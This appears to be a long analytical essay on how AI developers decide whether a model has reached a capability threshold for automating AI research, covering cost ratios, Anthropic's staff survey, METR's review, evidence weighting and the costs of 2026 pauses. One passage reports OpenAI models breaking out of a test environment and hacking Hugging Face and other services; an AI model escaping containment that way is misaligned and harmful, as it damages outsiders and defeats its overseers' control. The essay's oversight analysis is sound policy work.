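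A tenfold uncertainty in the cost ratio has a limited effect on the pass mark. Raising the ratio from 1 to 10, or from 10 to 100, lowers the pass mark by three tasks out of 20. In a test of 200 tasks, going from 10 to 100 would lower it by only three or four percentage points. Underestimating the ratio raises the average cost more than overestimating it does. If the true ratio is 100 and the developer uses 10, its average cost is 2.7 times as high as necessary, compared with about 38% higher than necessary if the true ratio is 10 and it uses 100.

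A developer that is unsure of the cost ratio should use its average, because expected costs rise in proportion to the ratio. If 10 and 100 seem equally likely, the average is 55 and the pass mark is 8. Extreme guesses can dominate an average, though. A 1% chance that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm adds 100 to the average, which is enough to lower the pass mark to 7 however small the other estimates are. Critics will say that such guesses shouldn't decide anything, and defenders will reply that rare disasters are the reason for having capability levels. Test scores can't settle that dispute, so a developer should show how much of its cost ratio comes from the most extreme scenarios.

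## Deciding by informed judgement, with surveys as evidence

A developer can also decide by informed judgement. Experienced people look at everything the developer knows about a system, including test scores, staff reports, records of real use and the history of earlier models, and then decide without a formula whether it has reached the capability level.

### What the test suites miss

People who favour judgement point out that tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the thresholds on most of its research tasks. The model sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, when the threshold was 4-fold. In an experimental set-up, it also sped up low-level code 427-fold, a result that Anthropic estimated would take an expert more than 40 hours to achieve. The company concluded that most of its automated tests could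 no longer help rule out the capability level, then defined as the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job.

Yet the same model failed a significant number of real tasks at Anthropic that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff thought it lacked "taste", lost track of context in large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. But it sometimes finished a week of junior-level work in less than a day, with some human help. A suite of short tasks with clear scoring mostly captures the successes, while a colleague who works with the model every day also sees the failures.

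Anthropic also argues that building a representative set of tasks could cost more and work less well than studying how its models affect its own research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They list staff surveys among more than a dozen measures, and recommend using several together because no single measure tracks automation perfectly.

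Judgement can also override a reassuring test, as it did when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity despite its failures on the hardest challenges.

### The policy change of February 2026

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the company judged whether each model had crossed fixed capability thresholds. If a model had crossed one, the company had to apply a specified standard of protection. For Opus 4.6, one team wrote up the evidence and another criticised the write-up before the company's leaders decided.

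Version 3 of the policy, which took effect that month, put more weight on overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. For each of four threats, Anthropic considers its models' capabilities and its safeguards, then describes the remaining risk in words. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

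An overall assessment avoids a sharp cut-off between nearly identical scores, and it can take account of good safeguards, which a capability test doesn't measure. But it is harder to check. Anyone can see whether a score is above 0.6, whereas Anthropic attaches no probability to its "very low" rating, so readers can't tell what evidence would have changed it.

Under the new format, Anthropic's rating for AI research still depended on a capability question, which Anthropic answered mainly with a staff survey. It based the rating on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the research, and didn't separately discuss how people used the model or how it behaved.

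OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group likewise weighs all the evidence before it recommends a verdict, and outsiders have the same trouble checking its work. For example, they can't compare Astra's score on research bugs with OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI hasn't published it.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. A "yes" meant a probability above 50%. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

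Several of the five who said yes had given other answers that were inconsistent with it. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either misjudged the standard, taking it to be easier or different, or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

That count was slightly wrong, and the correct result was 15 noes and one missing answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

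Asking people about contradictory answers was sensible, but Anthropic followed up only with those who had said yes, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder job than the one Anthropic meant.

If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, even a true 0 of 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff saying yes, which is the upper 95% bound from the formula for an unbroken run of failures. Counting the missing answer as a yes raises the bound to 26%. With the original five yeses, the lower and upper bounds are about 13% and 55%.

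None of these percentages is the probability that Opus 4.6 had reached the level. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the probability at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the count would still have been 0 of 16. But a developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should declare at any probability above about 9%, so in that case it should declare even though all its staff answered "unlikely".

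### Three surveys compared

Anthropic ran similar surveys for the models before and after Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 system card describes the earlier survey, and *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a result from the later one, for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column shows how productive people felt with AI compared with working without it.

| Model | Respondents | Said it could replace a junior researcher | Self-reported productivity |
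|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | None | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 5 at first; none, with one answer missing, after follow-up | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 thought it already could | About 4 times |

The Opus 4.5 group spent more than two hours each testing the model on their own work, and most were among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. Two of them, with significant caveats, described the model as close to a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recruited more widely because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

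Any trend is hard to read because the groups and questions differ. Two of 16 people at first thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher, while only one of 18 thought so of the later Mythos Preview. Chance or a change in who took part could easily explain that difference. Over the same period, self-reported productivity roughly doubled, so a reader would see a great deal of progress in the productivity answers but none in the replacement answers.

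Anthropic had also set a rule in advance for Opus 4.5. It would rule the level out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below 3x. This was generous, since eight of the 18 participants could have said yes without changing the verdict. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such threshold, and said only that it would expect many yeses from across the company if a model had reached the level. The original five yeses out of 16 would already have ruled the level out under the older rule, so the follow-up wasn't needed for that, but it made the result look much more decisive.

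### METR's review

METR published its review of Anthropic's conclusion in May 2026. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

Much of the criticism concerns the survey. METR considered the small sample a minor problem and the coarse answer options a significant one. A larger sample would not have fixed the second problem, because even if a thousand people chose "less than 50%", that wouldn't show that the probability was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

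METR also worried about the survey's wording. The title referred to the safety level at stake, and the introduction said that staff's answers would be one of the main inputs to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff could reasonably infer which answer the company expected. METR added that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a direct conversation than in a survey, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

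The other main objection was that Anthropic had asked about full automation, when research could speed up dramatically well before that. If AI systems ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Even a perfect survey about whether AI could replace junior staff would not have ruled this out.

METR also reached its verdict by judgement. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research in months of public use. This is good evidence, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February. A company that has to decide before release can't rely on evidence from public use.

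Anthropic gave METR more information during the review, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR thought lowered the estimated risk. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the count of survey answers and to specify that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements in tools. METR published one review of the original report and another that took these expected changes into account, with the same main criticisms in both. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and removed nothing from the text.

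By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" instead of "very low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic expressed noticeably less confidence than before because its best task-based tests were saturated.

### Feeling faster and being faster

METR distrusts staff surveys partly because of its own experiments. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

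The programmers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were actually working at 1/1.19, or 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If staff at Anthropic overestimated theirs by the same factor, a reported doubling would be a gain of about 40%. But there is no strong reason to expect the same error from Anthropic's staff, since the programmers had less experience with AI tools and were using much weaker ones.

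In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had also taken part in the first study now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits finished them an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought that AI was probably speeding people up by more than these estimates.

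The problem was that the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI had dropped out. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people who would otherwise have accepted the restriction. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. A developer that wants to measure speed-up among its own staff will probably have the same problem, since few people will agree to give up a tool they now depend on.

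Even an accurate answer about personal productivity needs interpreting. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview means. Read literally, the figure would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee worked four hours for every hour they work now. But a programmer who now writes code four times as fast might give the same answer even if they still spend half the week on meetings, planning and waiting for experiments.

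Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to avoid self-reports by using Anthropic's claim that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a personal speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI often writes longer code than necessary and people use it for projects that are barely worth doing.

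The company as a whole speeds up by less than its researchers do, since research also needs computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that overall progress rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 when computing power stays the same. A personal speed-up of 2.8 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and a true fourfold speed-up would make it about 2.1 times as fast. A threshold at double the usual rate falls between the two, so a developer needs to be clear about what its staff are estimating.

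### Joining a test and a survey

A developer can make its judgement easier to check by stating how strongly each piece of evidence should move it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the "strength of the evidence" in Kaur's formula: how many times more probable the evidence is if the system has reached the level than if it has not. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the system has reached the level, and a ratio of 1/3 cuts them to a third. When pieces of evidence are independent, the developer can multiply their ratios:

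new odds = old odds × ratio for the first piece × ratio for the second piece

Two pieces of evidence are "independent" here if, once you know whether the system has reached the level, learning one doesn't help you predict the other.

In the invented example, a score of 11 out of 20 and a uniform prior gave a 31% probability that the system had reached the line, which is odds of 0.31 / 0.69, or about 0.45. Suppose the developer also asks 16 staff whether the system has reached the level, and all of them say no. The developer believes, from experience with earlier models, that a staff member says yes 60% of the time when a system has reached the level and 5% of the time when it hasn't.

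A single "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. If the developer treats the 16 answers as independent, it raises 0.42 to the 16th power and gets about one in a million. The probability that the system has reached the level falls from 31% to less than one in two million, which is far more certainty than the answers of 16 colleagues can justify.

Treating the 16 answers as independent is a mistake because the people share sources of error. They work at the same company with the same tools, read the same question and probably talk to one another about the model. If the tools keep the model from showing an ability, or the wording encourages people to answer no, all 16 may be wrong in the same way.

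Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes everyone say no, whatever the truth. If the system has reached the level, the chance of 16 noes is almost exactly 10%, since it would be negligible without the fault. If the system hasn't reached the level, the chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95^16, or about 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20, so the odds that the system has reached the level fall from 0.45 to 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

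| Chance of a common fault | Likelihood ratio of 16 noes | Probability that the system has reached the level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | Under 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.11 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 14% |

With a cost ratio of 10, the developer should declare if it thinks the chance of a common fault is above about 11%. The argument is then about whether the survey was well designed, which was the main focus of METR's criticism.

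Asking more people doesn't solve this. If 50 people all said no, the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.59, making the survey weaker evidence than a smaller one. Among 50 honest and independent answers, there should be a few mistaken yeses, so complete agreement suggests something is wrong with the survey. In spring 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how they use AI, and a sample of that size is useful mainly for showing how much people disagree.

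The result also depends heavily on which answers the developer counts and how often staff wrongly say yes. If five of the 16 had said yes, as Anthropic's staff did at first, the likelihood ratio would be about 18 in favour, and the probability would rise from 31% to 89%. But if staff wrongly say yes 20% of the time rather than 5%, the same five answers would be evidence against, and the probability would fall from 31% to 5%. A developer that hasn't checked how often its staff are wrong can't tell which probability is closer to the truth.

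Staff who have seen the test score may repeat it in their survey answers, and the developer would then count it twice. The developer should therefore survey staff before showing them the results. Two test suites that the same team built from similar short tasks also deserve less weight than two independent tests, because a model that is good at short tasks will do well on both suites.

### Giving more weight to better judges

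Some colleagues are better judges than others, and seniority and confidence are poor guides to which ones. Roger Cooke developed a method for risk analysis that weights experts by their record on questions with known answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

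Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much through bad luck. With N questions, observed shares s and ideal shares p, it is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four ranges. The method multiplies this by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and can give no weight at all to experts whose calibration is too poor. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

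Suppose two researchers each answer ten questions. For Ana, one true value falls below her lowest number, four fall in the range above it, five in the next range and none above her highest number. Her calibration score is about 0.68. Ben is overconfident, with three true values below his lowest number and three above his highest, and his score is about 0.002. Ben's ranges may be narrower, but that would rarely make up for a calibration score more than 300 times smaller than Ana's, so the combined forecast would depend almost entirely on her answers.

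An AI developer could ask its staff suitable questions about its own work, such as how many of a model's next 20 code changes will pass review without corrections, or how long a task will take with and without AI. It could learn the answers within weeks. Programmers in METR's 2025 experiment answered a similar question, and on average they were wrong even about the direction of the effect. If everyone scores badly, weighting their answers by score won't help, because even the best scorers may be poor judges.

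Ten questions is also a small sample, and someone who is good at predicting code reviews may not be good at predicting whether a system could replace a researcher. No developer has a set of past systems for which it knows the answer to that second question. But a record of employees' predictions on smaller questions would at least give a developer a reason to trust one employee's 5% over another's 40%, and the developer would have to ask for such percentages to build the record.

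## What a false alarm and a miss cost

A 5% chance that a system has reached a capability level may justify declaring that it has, depending on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm. Supporters of different decision rules often disagree about that comparison before they disagree about statistics. People who want proof that a system has the capability tend to worry about needless halts, while those who want it ruled out worry about a dangerous system behind weak safeguards.

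### Who pays for each mistake

| Mistake | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Delays to research and releases | The developer, its investors and its customers |
| False alarm | Security staff, and computing power for monitoring | The developer |
| False alarm | Interruptions to legitimate work | Users |
| False alarm | Lost ground to rivals | The developer, and the public if the rivals are less careful |
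| False alarm | Less belief in the next warning | Anyone who relies on such warnings |
| Miss | Theft or misuse of a poorly guarded system | Mostly outsiders |
| Miss | New abilities that arrive before anyone has prepared for them | Everyone |
| Miss | Repairs, lawsuits and loss of trust | The developer |

Weak safeguards harmed outsiders in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that they hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The cause was poor containment, not a failure to declare a level of research ability, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

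A miss in AI research could affect many more people. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Six months would then bring one to ten years of progress at the old rate, and safety tests and laws designed for that rate might not keep up.

It is hard to measure how much false alarms reduce people's belief in later warnings. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, about ten in eleven declarations made right at the 9% cut-off would be false, even if the developer had judged every probability correctly. Publishing the probability with each declaration would help people understand that a false alarm doesn't necessarily mean the developer was incompetent.

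Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flaws in the environments (simulated tasks) on which models train, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers doubtful. Problems were also appearing faster than the company could fix them.

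### What the pauses of 2026 cost

After the July hack, OpenAI temporarily stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

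OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a sum. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs. It also warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes block users' legitimate work, including work on defending against hackers.

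Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. It also paused training in higher-risk environments for several weeks, and most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Its biggest diversion of staff began in April, before the July incidents, when it started moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each of the 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, the total was about 37 person-years.

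These losses come from responding to an alarm, whether or not it is false. The hack was real, and OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A false alarm wastes only the part of the response that the developer wouldn't have wanted anyway. For example, when Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of them, which it needed to fix whether or not its models had reached any capability level.

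None of these pauses followed a declaration about AI research, and there are few earlier cases to learn from. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

### Six months until the next review

The harm from a miss depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a developer wrongly decides today that its best system is below the threshold, and won't review that decision for six months. If capability doubles every four months, capability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the next review. If the developer's best system can do 40-hour tasks today, its best system at the next review would be able to do 113-hour tasks, still under safeguards meant for a weaker system.

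Suppose also that the expected harm per month rises in proportion to capability. Over t months, measured in months of harm at the starting rate, the total is:

(4 / ln 2) × (2^(t/4) − 1)

Over six months, a miss costs 10.6 times its initial monthly cost, compared with 6 times if capability had stayed the same. A false alarm that leads to monitoring costs about the same every month. The table assumes that both mistakes last until the next review and that a miss initially costs three times as much per month as a false alarm.

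| Months until next review | Growth in capability | Harm from a miss, in months at the starting rate | Cost ratio | Declare if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 | 3.3 | 23% |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 3.9 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 10.6 | 5.3 | 16% |
| 12 | 8 times | 40.4 | 10.1 | 9% |

A developer that reviews its systems less often should therefore accept weaker evidence before declaring that a system has reached the level. The harm might not rise in proportion to capability. But capability may also grow faster than assumed after a miss of this kind, because a system that speeds up research could shorten the doubling time. If the doubling time fell to two months, capability would grow eightfold in six months.

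Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports a long time when new models appear every two months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a separate analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater research-related risks than earlier ones. This shortens the gap only if the company notices the change, and it may not if it has underestimated the model. OpenAI's lagging indicator also involves a delay, because the faster pace must last several months before the indicator is met.

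Outside review can take months too. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At the growth rate in this example, capability would have risen 1.9-fold in that time.

A halt also sets a developer back further when growth is fast. Stopping completely for two weeks would leave it about 8% behind where it would have been, and stopping for six months would leave it behind by a factor of 2.8. So although fast growth is a good reason to start monitoring early, it doesn't by itself justify halting early.

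### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. It said this situation had not yet arisen.

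If Anthropic is right, competition lowers the cost ratio by making a needless halt more damaging and reducing the harm that a justified halt can prevent. If a rival would release an equally capable but less well-guarded system two months later, a halt might delay the danger by only two months, and even a correct declaration might not justify halting.

But every company can make this argument about the others, so they could all keep going. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much ground a pause would lose, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss would be large enough to support its case.

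Anthropic also had trouble establishing when a model had crossed a threshold. Its announcement of the new policy describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company could not show that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It took precautions in these cases, but thought its uncertainty left it with a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

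Anthropic reports that it could put its Level 3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but it cites a RAND study that calls security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company might accept a false alarm every few months if it led only to Level 3 safeguards, but would be unlikely to accept one that forced it to stop work until it had solved an unsolved security problem.

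### Responding in steps

A developer can't work out a cost ratio until it has decided how it will respond to a declaration. Suppose the response costs K and would prevent harm worth H if the system has reached the level. A false alarm then costs K, and a miss costs H − K, because the harm occurs but the developer avoids the cost of the response. The response is worth making if the probability that the system has reached the level is above K / H.

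In the following invented example, a system that has reached the level would cause $1 billion of expected harm before the next review if nobody took precautions. Each row gives the extra cost and benefit of adding that step to the ones above it.

| Step | Cost | Further harm prevented | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor everything the system does | $10 million | $300 million | 3% |
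| Pause the largest training run | $100 million | $400 million | 25% |
| Halt all training | $200 million | $250 million | 80% |

The system that solved 11 of 20 tasks had a 31% probability of having reached the line. At that probability, the developer should monitor it and pause the largest run, but not halt all training. A declaration that triggered all three steps would cost $310 million and would prevent $950 million of harm if the system had reached the line, so the cut-off would be 33%. The developer would then take none of the steps, including the two that were worth taking.

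Companies already do some of this. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a system at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to show that a top-priority monitoring alert is false, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This applies the upper-bound rule's burden of proof to a single alert, and it is easy to accept because a mistaken pause interrupts only the activity that set off the alert.

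Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding precautions, but version 3.4 doesn't add any.

Critics worry that a developer will keep taking the cheap steps and never reach the expensive one. In the invented example, the developer could avoid both pausing the largest run and halting all training, without disputing any test score, by claiming that monitoring prevents $800 million of the harm rather than $300 million. If the other two steps remove the same shares of the remaining harm as before, the cut-off for pausing the largest run rises from 25% to 88%. Halting all training would prevent only $71 million of harm and cost $200 million, so no probability could justify it.

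Exaggerating like this would be easy, because few outsiders can check how well a company's monitoring works. Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this complaint about Anthropic's policy, which relies on strong arguments for safety rather than fixed requirements. He writes, "They decide what is a good argument." He also objects that the policy has no required check that can stop a release.

Developers could answer this by stating, before they test the system, what probability or evidence would trigger each step. They could also let outsiders measure how many planted attacks the monitoring catches. Without these measures, graded responses are still better than an all-or-nothing rule when the developer is honest, but they give a dishonest developer more numbers to adjust.

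### Who should judge

A developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm for society, and the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm but a fifth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad, so it would wait until the probability that the system has reached the capability level is 33% instead of 9%. With a uniform prior, it would declare when the system solves 12 of 20 tasks instead of 10 of 20. It could do this without lying about the evidence, by counting only its own losses.

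Developers' financial stake in the answer is the main argument against letting them judge alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, possibly in the largest such sale ever. A costly declaration then could hurt many people inside the company. But a financial stake doesn't always lead a developer to deny reaching a threshold, since, according to Zinner, Anthropic determined that month that it had met its threshold for AI research.

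Developers can reply that outsiders know less, work more slowly and may have a bias of their own. A reviewer who loses nothing from a delay has little reason to avoid false alarms, and may look worse after missing a danger than after warning of one that never appeared. METR, for instance, gets access to models from companies but is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. That protects it from pressure to approve a system, but METR doesn't bear the losses when a system is held back.

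Secrecy is another obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a lot of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative so that confidential information wouldn't speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

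Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called METR's work "a good illustration" of why the company supports placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Such evaluators could see confidential evidence as it arrives instead of months later.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

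Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued after the August pause that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether companies do so voluntarily or are required to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her argument, adds that the public has no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. One compromise would be to let an outside evaluator order only the less disruptive precautions, and require the developer to publish its reasons if it refuses the more disruptive ones. This would prevent the evaluator from stopping a company's research by mistake, while keeping the company from quietly ignoring a warning.

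### What data would narrow the ratio

Developers could already publish much better figures on the losses from false alarms. For each pause, they could report how many days each project lost, how much computing power sat idle, how many people changed jobs and how much of the security work the developer would have done anyway. Most of this wouldn't reveal how they train their models. A record of every alarm, whether later evidence confirmed it and how long that took would show how often these losses were unnecessary. Dates of comparable releases before and after a pause would give some idea of how far the developer fell behind its rivals, although other things affect those dates too.

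Companies that suffered break-ins could report what the damage and repairs cost. Tests with planted attacks could measure how much harm each precaution is likely to prevent, and user complaints could show how much legitimate work that precaution interrupts.

The expected harm from a disaster would remain very uncertain, because there is no record of disasters caused by automated AI research. In the invented example, if the harm were ten times as large, the cut-off for halting all training would fall from 80% to 8%. If the harm were a tenth as large, no probability would justify a halt, but a probability above 33% would still justify monitoring. Better data could settle many arguments about monitoring, but the decision to halt would still depend heavily on how much harm people think a disaster could do.

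## Whether trend forecasts may count as evidence

A developer that applies the expected-cost rule needs a probability as well as a cost ratio, and evaluators disagree about what evidence to base that probability on. Some use only the system's own results. Others start from the capability level that the trend across earlier models suggests, then adjust for the system's results.

One argument for judging by results alone is that trend forecasts can lead to different verdicts on identical results. Two systems could solve the same 11 of 20 tasks, one in January and the other in July. If scores have been rising, the forecast for July is higher, so the developer might announce that the July system has reached the capability level but make no announcement about the January one. Forecasters also choose which models to include, how far back to start and what curve to fit, which gives a developer more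 ways to get the verdict it wants.

The reply is that luck can easily shift a score on only 20 tasks, and a mediocre score is more likely to reflect bad luck than lack of ability if the trend gave strong reason to expect a good one. The uniform prior is also hard to believe here, since the previous model solved 40% of the tasks and the prior still gives a 20% chance that its successor's true success rate is below 20%.

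Trend forecasts should in principle count as evidence, because discarding relevant information doesn't make a probability more accurate. How much weight a forecast deserves depends on how often such forecasts are wrong. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 relied on expected future models, but a forecast can also change the conclusion drawn from a single system's test score.

### Turning a forecast into extra tasks

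In the invented example, the previous model solved 8 of the 20 tasks. Suppose the model before that solved 3. The score rose from 15% to 40%, so a straight-line forecast for the new system is 65%.

The developer then has to allow for the forecast being wrong. This one is twice the latest score minus the one before it (2 × 40% − 15%), so any error in the latest score counts double. The standard error is

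√(4 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percentage points, even if the trend really is a straight line. Results from other models and tests might narrow this. Say the developer settles on a forecast of 65% with a standard error of 14.4 points.

The last step is to express the forecast as a number of equivalent tasks. For a forecast m with standard error s, a beta distribution with the same average and spread is worth

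n = m × (1 − m) / s² − 1

tasks. Here that is 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.144² − 1, or about 10. The forecast from two scores alone would be worth only about three tasks.

The prior is therefore Beta(6.5, 3.5) instead of uniform, as if the system had already solved 6.5 of 10 tasks. Adding the 11 successes and 9 failures gives Beta(17.5, 12.5), which puts the probability that the system has reached the 60% line at 43.5%, compared with 31% under the uniform prior. The cost ratio at which the verdict changes falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

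| Tasks solved | Probability without the forecast | Probability with it | Flip point without it | Flip point with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 4% | 10% | 27 | 9.0 |
| 9 of 20 | 8% | 18% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 10 of 20 | 17% | 30% | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 11 of 20 | 31% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 12 of 20 | 48% | 58% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the minimum score for a declaration falls from 10 to 8.

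The evaluator who arrived at a probability of only 5% did so because they gave full weight to the previous model's score of 8 out of 20, which effectively assumes that the new system is no better than the old one. Earlier scores can therefore raise or lower the probability, depending on whether the evaluator expects progress to continue.

### Where the forecasts come from

Extrapolating past scores on one test works poorly over long periods, because scores can't rise above 100% and models soon get close to that on most tests. Forecasters therefore combine results from many tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built an early version, the observational scaling law, from about 100 public models (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). Older scaling laws predicted a model's performance from the computing power used to train it, and usually worked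 only within one family of similar models.

Ruan and colleagues found that three numbers captured about 97% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. The first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. They then predicted performance on a harder task with

success rate ≈ σ(β · S + α)

where S holds the model's three ability scores, β gives the weight of each one for this task, α shifts the curve, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

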